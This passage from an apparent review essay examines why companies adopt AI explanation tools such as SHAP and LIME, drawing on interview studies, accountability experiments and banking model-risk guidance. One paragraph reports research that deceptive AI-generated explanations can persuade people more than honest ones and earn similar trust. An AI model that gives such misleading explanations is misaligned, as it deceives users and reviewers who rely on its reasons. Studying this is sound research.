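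The interviews also allow a rough comparison between strict and lenient regulators. P9, who runs an AI vendor in Asia, said regulators in a more mature market would ask how the model works, but under the weak local regime "I don't really get the questions." P6's credit model was also in Asia, but P6 still had to explain it to the business team. A manager inside the bank wanted an explanation even though the regulator was undemanding. However, P9 and P6 work at different companies, and their products may differ as much as their regulators do.

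### When nobody knows what the rule requires

People can choose a tool for compliance only if they know what compliance requires. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews about the EU AI Act with eight experts in law, compliance and AI, held between December 2024 and March 2025. Article 13 of the Act requires that users can interpret the output of a high-risk system, and Article 14 requires human oversight that prevents undue reliance on it. The experts complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. They also said that many companies lack staff who can use explanation tools correctly, and one called SHAP too technical for most end users.

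Several participants expected companies to respond with superficial explanations, a worry that the paper sums up as "checking the box". This would be decoupling, as in prediction 3, but participants were mostly forecasting it. The main compliance deadlines had not yet arrived, and the interviewers asked about challenges that people had "faced (or foresee)" without separating the two. A background note in the interview guide also described explainability as essential to meeting the Act's requirements, which may have discouraged participants from disagreeing. The study is stronger evidence that the rules confused people than that companies were already producing superficial explanations.

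### Why practitioners reject tools

Some explanations fail because they contradict an expert. The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied generally checked explanations against the judgement of loan officers, doctors and other specialists, which they treated as the truth. This is risky because an explanation that seems wrong to an expert may accurately describe a model that works in an unexpected way. At one company building software to read drivers' faces, the detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers found this useful, but a customer would probably have concluded that the product was broken, which may be one reason why companies prefer to keep such explanations internal.

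Interviewees also often complain about instability. The finance data scientist who had won over internal audit called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the choice of inputs. LIME generates random variations of a case, and a new set can produce different reasons for the same decision. SHAP gave consistent results, though the data scientist would not say that this made them good enough. Prediction 2 leads us to expect a preference for repeatable output, but an engineer looking for a bug needs it too.

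Some tools that people want take too much computation to be practical. Influence functions estimate which past cases in the training data did most to shape a prediction. Over half of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' second group preferred them for finding such cases, but only one had deployed them. It was an insurance company that wanted to show drivers which earlier drivers had affected their premiums. The calculation took too long, and when the company ran it anyway, it mostly picked out extreme cases that affected everybody's premium. People interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues said that the size of language models made even their usual methods infeasible, and some also complained that nobody was maintaining the software libraries.

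Explanations can also reveal too much. Nine of the 14 practitioners in Habiba and colleagues' study said explainability conflicts with security or privacy. Seven mentioned a conflict with accuracy, and six with computing performance and resources. One practitioner had worked on detecting car insurance fraud, where fraudsters can use an explanation of why a claim looks suspicious to write a more convincing one. The risk of revealing too much applies mainly to explanations for outsiders, so companies have a reason to tell applicants and claimants less than they tell their own engineers, even if no reviewer influences the choice.

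Finally, Bhatt and colleagues found that some organisations had no clear idea of what they wanted an explanation for and no framework for deciding. They recommend asking the intended readers what they would need to know to understand, trust or contest a prediction. A company that skips this step also has no way to tell whether the tool works. This may partly explain why, several years later, the people who worked with text models still found it hard to judge the quality of their explanations.

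### Reviewers or usefulness?

The interviews support one part of Prediction 1, that the people affected by a decision come last, better than the other, that reviewers come first. Affected people did come last in both Bhatt and colleagues' examples and the German interviews, though the difficulty of explaining models to laypeople and the fear of fraud could explain much of the neglect of applicants. Reviewers did not clearly come first, since the main audience before 2020 was engineers, who impose no consequences on anybody. The best evidence of reviewers' influence comes from banks and other financial firms, where a model needs internal approval before anyone can use it.

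A survey seems to favour prediction 5, that tools spread because they are cheap or useful. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about the goals of a recent project. About 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust and 53% to debug a model. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations.

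That figure probably understates the role of reviewers. Some respondents were researchers, who may have no regulator to satisfy. "Trust" may include the trust of a manager or an auditor. Practitioners who take compliance for granted, as P2 did, may not think to list it as a goal. Still, more than half the group mentioned debugging, which engineers would want to do even if nobody checked their work.

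In some workplaces the two motives are hard to separate, because the same explanation can help people do their work and satisfy their reviewers. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners in safety-critical industries who used AI tools to help define what a new system must do. When a tool gave no reasons for its output, they had to check the output by hand, which often cancelled out the time saved. The lack of reasons also made compliance harder.

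The clearest evidence against prediction 5 is the extra work some teams put into presenting their results. P6 already had the SHAP plots and gained nothing as an engineer by sorting the inputs into categories by hand. The finance data scientist prepared plots that the compliance staff could pass to their superiors. Price and usefulness may explain why so many engineers have SHAP installed, but the need for approval better explains why teams spend time translating its output for particular people inside the company.

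### What interviews cannot show

None of these studies set out to check what people said against software logs or internal documents. Someone who reports using SHAP may run it on every model or may have tried it twice. Bhatt and colleagues describe risk analysts who reviewed Shapley values before a launch, but report no case in which the values stopped a launch. Evite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify participants' accounts, and that these may leave out abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems.

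The people who agree to talk are also unusual. For the study of text models, researchers contacted 94 experts and conducted 15 interviews. For the study of the AI Act, researchers contacted 50 and interviewed eight. Most of the studies looked for people with experience of AI or explanation tools, so they probably missed many teams that had rejected such tools immediately. Bhatt and colleagues' first group, whose teams did not use the tools, is a partial exception. Hong and colleagues spoke mainly to data scientists, so much of what they report about auditors is the builders' impression of what auditors want.

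Questions about compliance are especially delicate. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of data quality and regulation, draws on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU. The researchers held informal conversations with most of them beforehand to build trust, promised anonymity and stressed that they were not assessing anyone's compliance. Even with such precautions, an employee whose company produces explanations for show has good reasons to keep quiet about it, so few admissions are weak evidence that the practice is rare.

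Interviews cannot establish cause. The finance data scientist believed that explanations had won internal audit's trust and, with it, more freedom for the team. But the auditors may instead have relaxed because several years had passed without a model failing, and the study does not include their account.

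## What oversight staff say about winning managers' approval

Large technology companies employ people to check whether their AI systems are fair, safe and explainable, which the industry calls responsible AI work. These employees seldom decide what the company builds or when it goes on sale. To run a test, they need engineers' time and sometimes money for new data, and they usually have to persuade a manager to provide either.

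*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often prioritize developing AI products over responsible AI. Responsible AI teams are short of people, and model developers or product teams often set their timetables and budgets. Start-ups find it even harder to spare resources for this work.

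The count covers papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't measure how many companies have it. Much of the evidence also comes from complaints by the people who do the work, and staff in most departments would probably say they lack time and money. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with participants in the United States, about 80% and about 38%, but most participants are Western either way. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

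### Four arguments for managers

According to the review, staff try to win support for responsible AI by making the work easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, or invoking regulation. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 people at 13 companies what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Because the questions were mainly about successes, the interviews show which arguments have worked somewhere but not how often they fail.

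Many participants said that managers and engineers were far more likely to accept a check that took little effort. Staff therefore attach their work to changes already under way. P1, at a healthcare company, used a move to new hardware as the occasion for a change the responsible AI staff wanted. P12, at a social media company, said that methods that correct a model's outputs are easier to introduce than methods that change how the model learns, because the latter require coordination with many engineering teams. Convenience probably also favours SHAP and LIME over models that are interpretable from the start. This supports prediction 5, that tools that take little effort spread regardless of what reviewers ask for.

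All 16 participants mentioned the fear of bad press. P15 had found that pointing to other companies' failures worked best. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and heard that staff brought questions such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" into decision-making meetings. But the same fear can suppress responsible AI work. P12's employer was so worried about criticism that it would not talk publicly about the work or introduce anything that would make it visible.

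Lawsuits have a similarly mixed effect. P8, who worked at a large entertainment company, pointed out that even a weak case can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents, which is a reason to deal with problems early. P8 also said companies are unsure whether doing the work itself creates legal risk. This uncertainty is in line with Prediction 4, on costly knowledge, but one or two interviews can't show how common it is.

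Customers came up in 13 of the 16 interviews, and participants in healthcare and finance seemed to care most about them. The review cites only two studies in which explainability work gained support after customers asked for it, so the evidence for the argument from customer demand is thinner than for the others. The argument also does little for people affected by a system they never chose, such as loan applicants. Moss and Metcalf (2020) add that ethics staff have information only about their company's users, so effects on everyone else are hard to see. This fits prediction 1, that companies choose tools to suit whoever can impose consequences.

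Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' participants mentioned legal compliance, above all the risk of a fine. P13, who worked in finance, said their company already followed a much stricter standard than the law required in case the rules changed. P4, also in finance, saw a reason to wait, because early work might conflict with later rules. Existing rules can also make bias tools harder to use, since measuring bias often requires data on gender or race, which the law may restrict. P15 described collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender.

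The review also finds that the prospect of regulation alone often leads companies to write policies and create jobs. This makes regulators' influence harder to measure. If companies adopt a tool a year before a rule takes effect, comparing the months just before and after the deadline will understate the rule's influence.

### Responsibility without authority

Metcalf, Moss and boyd, in *Owning Ethics*, call the people who do this work "ethics owners". In corporate speech, owning a project means being responsible for it, often across several divisions. *Owning Ethics* argues that the technology industry's commitment to ethics is in danger of being absorbed by older commitments to markets, technical solutions and meritocracy. The review cites the study for cases in which employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

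Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but the staff had no power to insist on anything and had to rely on persuasion and personal contacts. Launch dates, performance metrics and reorganisations often determined whether a team followed their advice.

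Suppose a product team asks for a fairness review eight weeks before launch. A week later, a test with a free toolkit shows that the model makes more errors for one group of users. Fixing this would take six weeks of relabelling data and three weeks of retraining, which would delay the launch by two weeks. If the team had run the same test six months earlier, it could have fixed the model without any delay, so only the earlier test is likely to change the product.

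The numbers are invented, but Ali and colleagues' interviewees described each part of this sequence. Senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Product managers control the time and money, and teams often consult ethics staff only after they have trained the model. Someone senior must then be willing to delay the launch. Morgan (the names are pseudonyms), a former engineer and ethics worker at a large company, said that sometimes no vice-president would. Dave left an employer partly because the job would have meant telling teams to cancel launches, with no protection against the consequences.

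Reviews can come late without anyone evading them, because a small group of specialists can't join every project at the start. P13 told Wang and colleagues that thousands of teams were working on different models and that about 80% of the models were never released. As a compromise, P12's team asked for a delay of a fixed number of weeks, during which the product team had to show it was working on the problem. Product teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But effort is hard to enforce, and it doesn't help users if the fault is still there at the end.

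Performance metrics affect approval more slowly. Many technology companies judge success by a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' promotions depend on improving it. James, an intern at a company that relied on user engagement, had to look for proof that slowing activity on the platform would cost less than the harm it prevented. James never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on as before. In effect, the company required financial justification for a tool that might reduce engagement but not for its existing product.

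Engineers also wanted a target. When one ethics worker recommended fairness toolkits, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no legal standard and no clear answer. This gives some support to prediction 2, that organisations prefer tools with a standard output. But these engineers may just have wanted to know when they could stop, whereas Porter's officials wanted fixed calculations to defend themselves against distrustful outsiders.

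Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers couldn't work out how to present it in their performance reviews. Others had to express its value in clicks or in the number of customers who left. Some thought a misleading metric was worse than none. Interviewees also complained that employers rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An engineer in such a company has little to gain by proposing a three-rule list like the one Rudin compared with COMPAS.

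Reorganisations disrupt oversight work because it depends so much on personal relationships. Dave used to find out who had influence in a product team and make sure they were present when he presented results. When a company moves those people to other teams, this work has to start again. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. A tool built into the company's release software would probably survive such changes better than one that depends on a helpful colleague.

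The descriptions of managers in these accounts come mostly from other people. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Only four of the 25 people they interviewed worked outside responsible AI. One was Siva, a director who had never felt a need to consult the company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised Siva's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many product teams never consider whether to adopt an oversight tool.

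### More staff, more testing and more paperwork

The 2026 review finds changes in studies published since 2023. In earlier studies, people tested for fairness on their own initiative or after a public incident. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, such as responsible AI engineers and policy analysts, and established testing procedures. Some developers now test for fairness out of habit, and some companies include the quality of documentation in employees' performance targets.

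Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies. As companies create specialist jobs, researchers can more easily find specialists to interview, which may exaggerate the trend. One study avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. However, more attention does not guarantee more influence. P11 told Wang and colleagues that generative AI had made more people see why responsible AI mattered, but had given the business side even more momentum.

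The history of fairness toolkits is a useful test of prediction 5. Microsoft, IBM and Google all released free ones, yet studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners hardly knew them. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using such toolkits in their daily work. If a low price were enough for adoption, the toolkits should have spread sooner. But they took effort to use, because users had to learn the differences between several measures of bias and the software's explanations were often poor. New specialist staff, better training and the approaching EU AI Act could each have contributed to the later growth, but the review cannot separate their effects.

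Complaints about box-ticking have continued alongside these changes. Practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a compliance task and that fairness tests are sometimes done only for show. In one study the review cites, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

This looks like the decoupling in prediction 3, where the cause is a reviewer who cannot check the substance, but practitioners mostly blame a lack of time and staff. If they are right, a more expert reviewer would help only by forcing the company to spend more on the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that performance targets for documentation help only if nobody can write the document without doing the tests.

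### Branding or budgets

Some researchers think arguing for oversight on the basis of profit turns it into branding. The review cites studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harm. P8 told Wang and colleagues that companies compete to appear responsible, but because nobody agrees on how much they should do, a small effort is enough.

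Justifying oversight work on business grounds can also change its purpose. One team at a large manufacturer wanted as much data as possible, so P5 told them that explaining their system would get people to talk more and provide more data. That may have won support for explanations, but a team persuaded by this argument has no reason to keep an explanation that makes people share less. P5 also found plenty of interest in bias tests and privacy assessments, but less in effects on workers. Support that depends on profit is vulnerable when profits fall, and several participants said that hiring pauses had left less room for responsible AI.

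The reply is that these are the arguments managers respond to. Kate, who had worked in AI ethics at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. In several of the cases Rakova and colleagues describe, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release. Even a public gesture can help staff. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said that receiving an ethics award had motivated their organisation to live up to its reputation. P8, who had complained about performative displays of responsibility, also thought they could make room for more substantial work.

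The reply is more convincing on staff and budgets. Companies now have specialist jobs that were rare in 2019, and practitioners credit business arguments with much of the support they have won. The reply is less convincing on whether those staff can change a decision, the fourth degree of adoption. P5 described a team that tried to be "a steering wheel" and avoided being "a gate". Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held with people from industry, universities, government and civil society, several groups called for the power to veto an AI system regardless of any other consideration.

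A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. This rule gives oversight staff a say before the launch date is near, and they don't have to win over each product manager. Most of the interviewees who described the process liked it, but none is reported as saying that a committee had refused a product.

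## Experiments on policies, enforcement and explanations

In an experiment, researchers can give similar people different rules or explanations and compare the results, whereas interviews can't show what a team would have done under a different rule.

### Six policies for an eye-screening device

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) studied how 194 graduate students explained an AI product to the people who would use it. The students were taking a course on building software with machine learning. Most had experience in data science or software engineering from internships, research or jobs, and 29% had worked in industry.

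Each student received a trained neural network for a hypothetical low-cost device that checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to rate the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students had to write web pages that explained the product in general, as a handbook might, and the result for a single patient. The task took about eight hours. The students had already attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, and one of their two assigned readings was Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes.

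In the first semester, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to one of six policies. The short version was a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that called for plain-language documentation, notice that an automated system was in use, the name of whoever was responsible for it, and clear, timely and accessible explanations. The long version added specific requirements, such as describing the system's limitations, the personal data behind a decision and how to report harm. It also set an eighth-grade reading level for anything that untrained users would read. Each version came in three forms, one with the stated purpose of helping people and AI work together, one with that of preserving people's dignity, and one with no stated purpose. Students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

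The wording of the policies made little difference. Students tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it. They rarely named the responsible organisation, although all six policies required it. The stated purpose had no detectable effect. Many students claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. With only 17 to 26 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

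Almost all the explanations for individual patients (98%) marked areas of the eye image. About 63% of them used Anchors, which looks for parts of an input that are enough to produce the same output, and 19% used LIME. The course had covered both methods and free software was available, so these choices fit prediction 5, that tools spread because they are cheap or useful.

### Grading the students on compliance

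In the next semester, all 70 students received the long list of requirements, and their grades depended on meeting them. Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers checked, including describing the device's limitations. But only 20% of the students explained which personal data the device had used, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Compliance with the requirements for clear explanations and plain language did not improve significantly, and only four of the explanations for patients passed the reading-level test.

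Nahar and colleagues judged that about 88% of the students' work was probably incomprehensible without machine learning expertise. For the patient explanations, the figure was 87.7% without grading and 85.7% with it. Students used terms such as "confusion matrix", or highlighted part of an eye without explaining what the highlighting meant. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. One of the better explanations named the disease, warned that it could lead to blindness and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently.

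Grading was associated with one improvement in quality. Fewer explanations ignored how a nurse or patient would use the result, and the handbooks improved most. Students had to think about more than the model to meet the requirements on limitations and reporting. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that rewarding a document works when writing it requires some of the real work. Still, 24.3% of the graded handbooks and 78.6% of the graded patient explanations concentrated on the model and left out the setting.

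The comparison between semesters is weaker evidence than the comparison between wordings, because the researchers did not randomly choose which students to grade. The graded students came from a later class. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses or volunteers and the other page for patients, whereas the earlier students had to choose their own readers. Knowing the reader could alone have led students to give more practical advice. However, the graded policy left out the duty to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that duty did not rise, which suggests that grading caused the rise in compliance elsewhere.

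The researchers judged the quality of the explanations themselves, after interviewing doctors, patients and regulators. No nurses or patients tested the explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be more critical than ordinary users. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 40 explanations, which shows that they applied the same standard, but patients might judge the explanations differently.

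The students probably wrote poor explanations because they lacked skill, rather than because they were writing for the graders and neglecting patients. Almost every student described difficulty writing clearly, and one objected that documentation skills "aren't typically required of software experts". The explanations were also just as hard to follow when nobody graded compliance, so grading can't have caused the problem. Nahar and colleagues recommend training developers to see the product from the user's side, testing explanations on real readers, and writing policies that suggest concrete methods.

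### When having to justify a decision improves it

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on what people do when they expect to explain a decision. They asked when this accountability reduces biases in judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Hall (2015) cites their review as evidence that accountability can both reduce and increase bias, and lists other harmful effects, including more age stereotyping and wasted resources.

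Philip Tetlock's experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on its timing and audience. According to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, which discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's summary of the work, people explore a question more openly only if they learn before forming an opinion that they will be accountable, don't know the audience's views, and believe that the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. People who can't guess what the audience wants to hear have a reason to look for weaknesses in their own argument. Those who know the audience's view can save effort by adopting it, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

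These conditions are hard to meet when a company explains a finished model to a regulator. The team has already made its choices, and the regulator may have published its expectations. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview for *The Atlantic* that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters to find out what the public thinks. He also said that accountability almost always changes how people make decisions, but not always for the better.

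Much of this research uses students, but *Do the Right Thing* tested account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. This directly supports the mechanism behind prediction 1, that organisations choose tools to suit the reviewer who can impose consequences, though the staff were choosing arguments rather than tools.

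### Judging the method or the result

Psychologists distinguish between accountability for how people made a decision (process accountability) and for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). A bank that has to document how it built a credit model is under process accountability, while a manager who loses a bonus when borrowers default is under outcome accountability.

Most early experiments favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review studies in which people who had to justify their method searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to persist with a failing investment. But they doubt that these benefits carry over to companies. Most experimenters deliberately hid which method they thought was good, so participants had to find one they could defend to anybody. Companies usually tell staff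 which methods they approve of, so staff can follow an approved but poor method without criticism.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, lasting ten months. In it, 1,850 people predicted political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same training, including guidelines on good forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, method or both.

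Half of the method score came from a formula that counted things like how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were for their own predictions. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so a lower score is better. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18.

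| What the forecasters answered for | Average Brier score of the group's combined forecasts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and method | 0.297 |
| Method | 0.330 |

Forecasters held accountable only for their method made the least accurate predictions, but their written reasons improved other people's forecasts more than the reasons of those held accountable only for accuracy. Similarly, a company whose reviewers saw only its documentation might produce better explanations and worse decisions. Any kind of accountability may still be better than none. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, but it was not randomly chosen and received no training or feedback.

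Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgements on relatively simple tasks, but not on complex tasks that people had to judge as a whole. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports no effect on accuracy or strategy use.

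*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. People performed better under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, and better under process accountability in the three with simple tasks. This pattern is shaky because results varied widely within both sets of experiments, and the raters classed thinking up ideas for a new product as a simple task. The group sizes listed in the article also add up to 1,362 people, not the 1,080 it reports.

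Little of this research involves people who build AI. Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Elevating Developers’ Accountability Awareness in AI Systems Development* that tailored arguments about process or outcome accountability made AI developers more aware of their own accountability. But developers who feel more accountable may not choose better tools.

### Data scientists and planted faults

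Researchers can also test an oversight tool by hiding faults in a dataset and watching whether people find them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. They examined a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

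The researchers tested whether participants would notice six common problems. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the software because it was popular.

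Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with scrambled labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready. When asked how they would convince a customer, some participants relied on the plots and on stories they had made up to explain them. In a company, an explanation that misled the data scientist could therefore also mislead the reviewer.

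Participants read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, and the two underlying models were almost equally accurate. This modestly supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, although the plots also differed in design. More experienced participants were less easily misled by the scrambled plots.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar problem in a preregistered, controlled study of 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The paper attributes this to bounded rationality, the tendency of people with limited time and attention to settle for an answer that seems good enough.

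### Reasons that contain no information

An explanation can reassure people even if it tells them nothing. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason when the request was small, but did not help when it was large. Valerie Folkes later repeated part of the study and questioned whether people had ignored the content of the reasons.

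In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with software that recommended meals. People who saw an empty "placebic" explanation reported about as much trust as people who saw a real one. The study had only 30 participants, divided into three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

More recent studies compare good explanations with misleading ones. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who said they had based their trust on the explanation trusted the AI about as much when the explanation was misleading as when it was sound. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than honest ones. A reviewer who judges explanations by how convincing they seem would be vulnerable to misleading ones.

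People also report more trust when they get more explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) had participants make loan decisions with the help of AI. Their average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the presence of an explanation, while experts' trust depended more on how good the system was. An explanation provided only for show may therefore satisfy a bank's customers more easily than its expert validators.

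Greater trust is useful only if people become better at recognising when the AI is right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explanations of individual predictions improved neither this ability nor the accuracy of decisions made with the AI's help. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, found in one of its two experiments that a combined type of explanation raised people's trust without making it more appropriate.

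### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used these methods to understand models and explain them to customers and managers. Almost all the time, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To compare methods, they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They rarely compared the scores themselves, because attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP measure different things.

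Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal and the bank looks at the top three reasons from each.

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Low income |
| 2 | Low income | Missed payments |
| 3 | High use of credit | Short credit history |

Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of the top k inputs that appear in both lists. Here k is 3 and the lists share two inputs, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only inputs with the same position in both lists, so here it is 0.

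The researchers applied these and four other measures to six explanation methods on four datasets. With a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. With images, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both treated patches of the image as the inputs. Disagreement therefore depends heavily on the data and how the analyst divides it up.

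Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 people, about half of them from industry, explanations of a model trained on COMPAS data. Participants preferred KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements with other methods, and the least popular method in 7.0%. In about a third of the responses, participants cited the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data.

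The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements, comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing the easiest method to implement or the best documented one, and five did not know what to do. The other two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

A regulator who receives one list of reasons can't tell whether another method gave a different list. A company could exploit this by sending whichever list looked better, but the study has no evidence that anyone did so. Its participants did not have to answer to a reviewer, and the main reasons they gave were technical.

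*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. A company would then not have to explain two conflicting reports. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

### From experiments to companies

These experiments moderately support prediction 1. Advertising staff adjusted their arguments to the people they answered to, and graded students did more of what the graders checked. Patients gained little from the grading, but students had neglected them before it began, so habit and lack of training caused much of that neglect.

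Prediction 2, that accountability leads organisations to prefer standard outputs, has weaker support. Students used ready-made software when their grades did not depend on compliance, and data scientists favoured KernelSHAP with no reviewer present. None of the experiments varied the reviewer and recorded which tool people chose. Until someone does this, convenience is the simpler explanation for these preferences.

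The graded students met more of the formal requirements while their explanations remained hard to follow, which resembles the decoupling in prediction 3. But they had no launch to stop or diagnosis to reverse, so the experiment could not test whether explanations change decisions. A possible remedy comes from the forecasting tournament, where raters tried to use the written reasons in their own predictions, and forecasters whose scores depended on those ratings wrote reasons that helped. A company could test this by requiring a random subset of product teams to write explanations that work for a real nurse or borrower, and letting the others submit only a document.

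Companies might do better or worse than the students. A manufacturer of medical devices can consult doctors and designers, and Nahar and colleagues point out that regulation of such devices usually comes with training, consultants and layers of control. But company staff often know what their reviewers want to hear, which in Tetlock's account encourages conformity. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, the gap between forecasters judged on accuracy and those judged on method grew over the months, so an afternoon's experiment may underestimate how much a reviewer eventually changes people's work.

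## Banks and lenders under supervision

For decades, reviewers in banking have been able to ask how a model works. Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In 2011, six years before SHAP appeared, federal supervisors issued detailed guidance on checking models. US agencies withdrew or softened part of what they had asked for in 2025 and 2026.

### How a bank checks a model

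The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7. Its main principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought such people needed a reason to be critical, enough technical skill and enough standing in the bank to make developers act.

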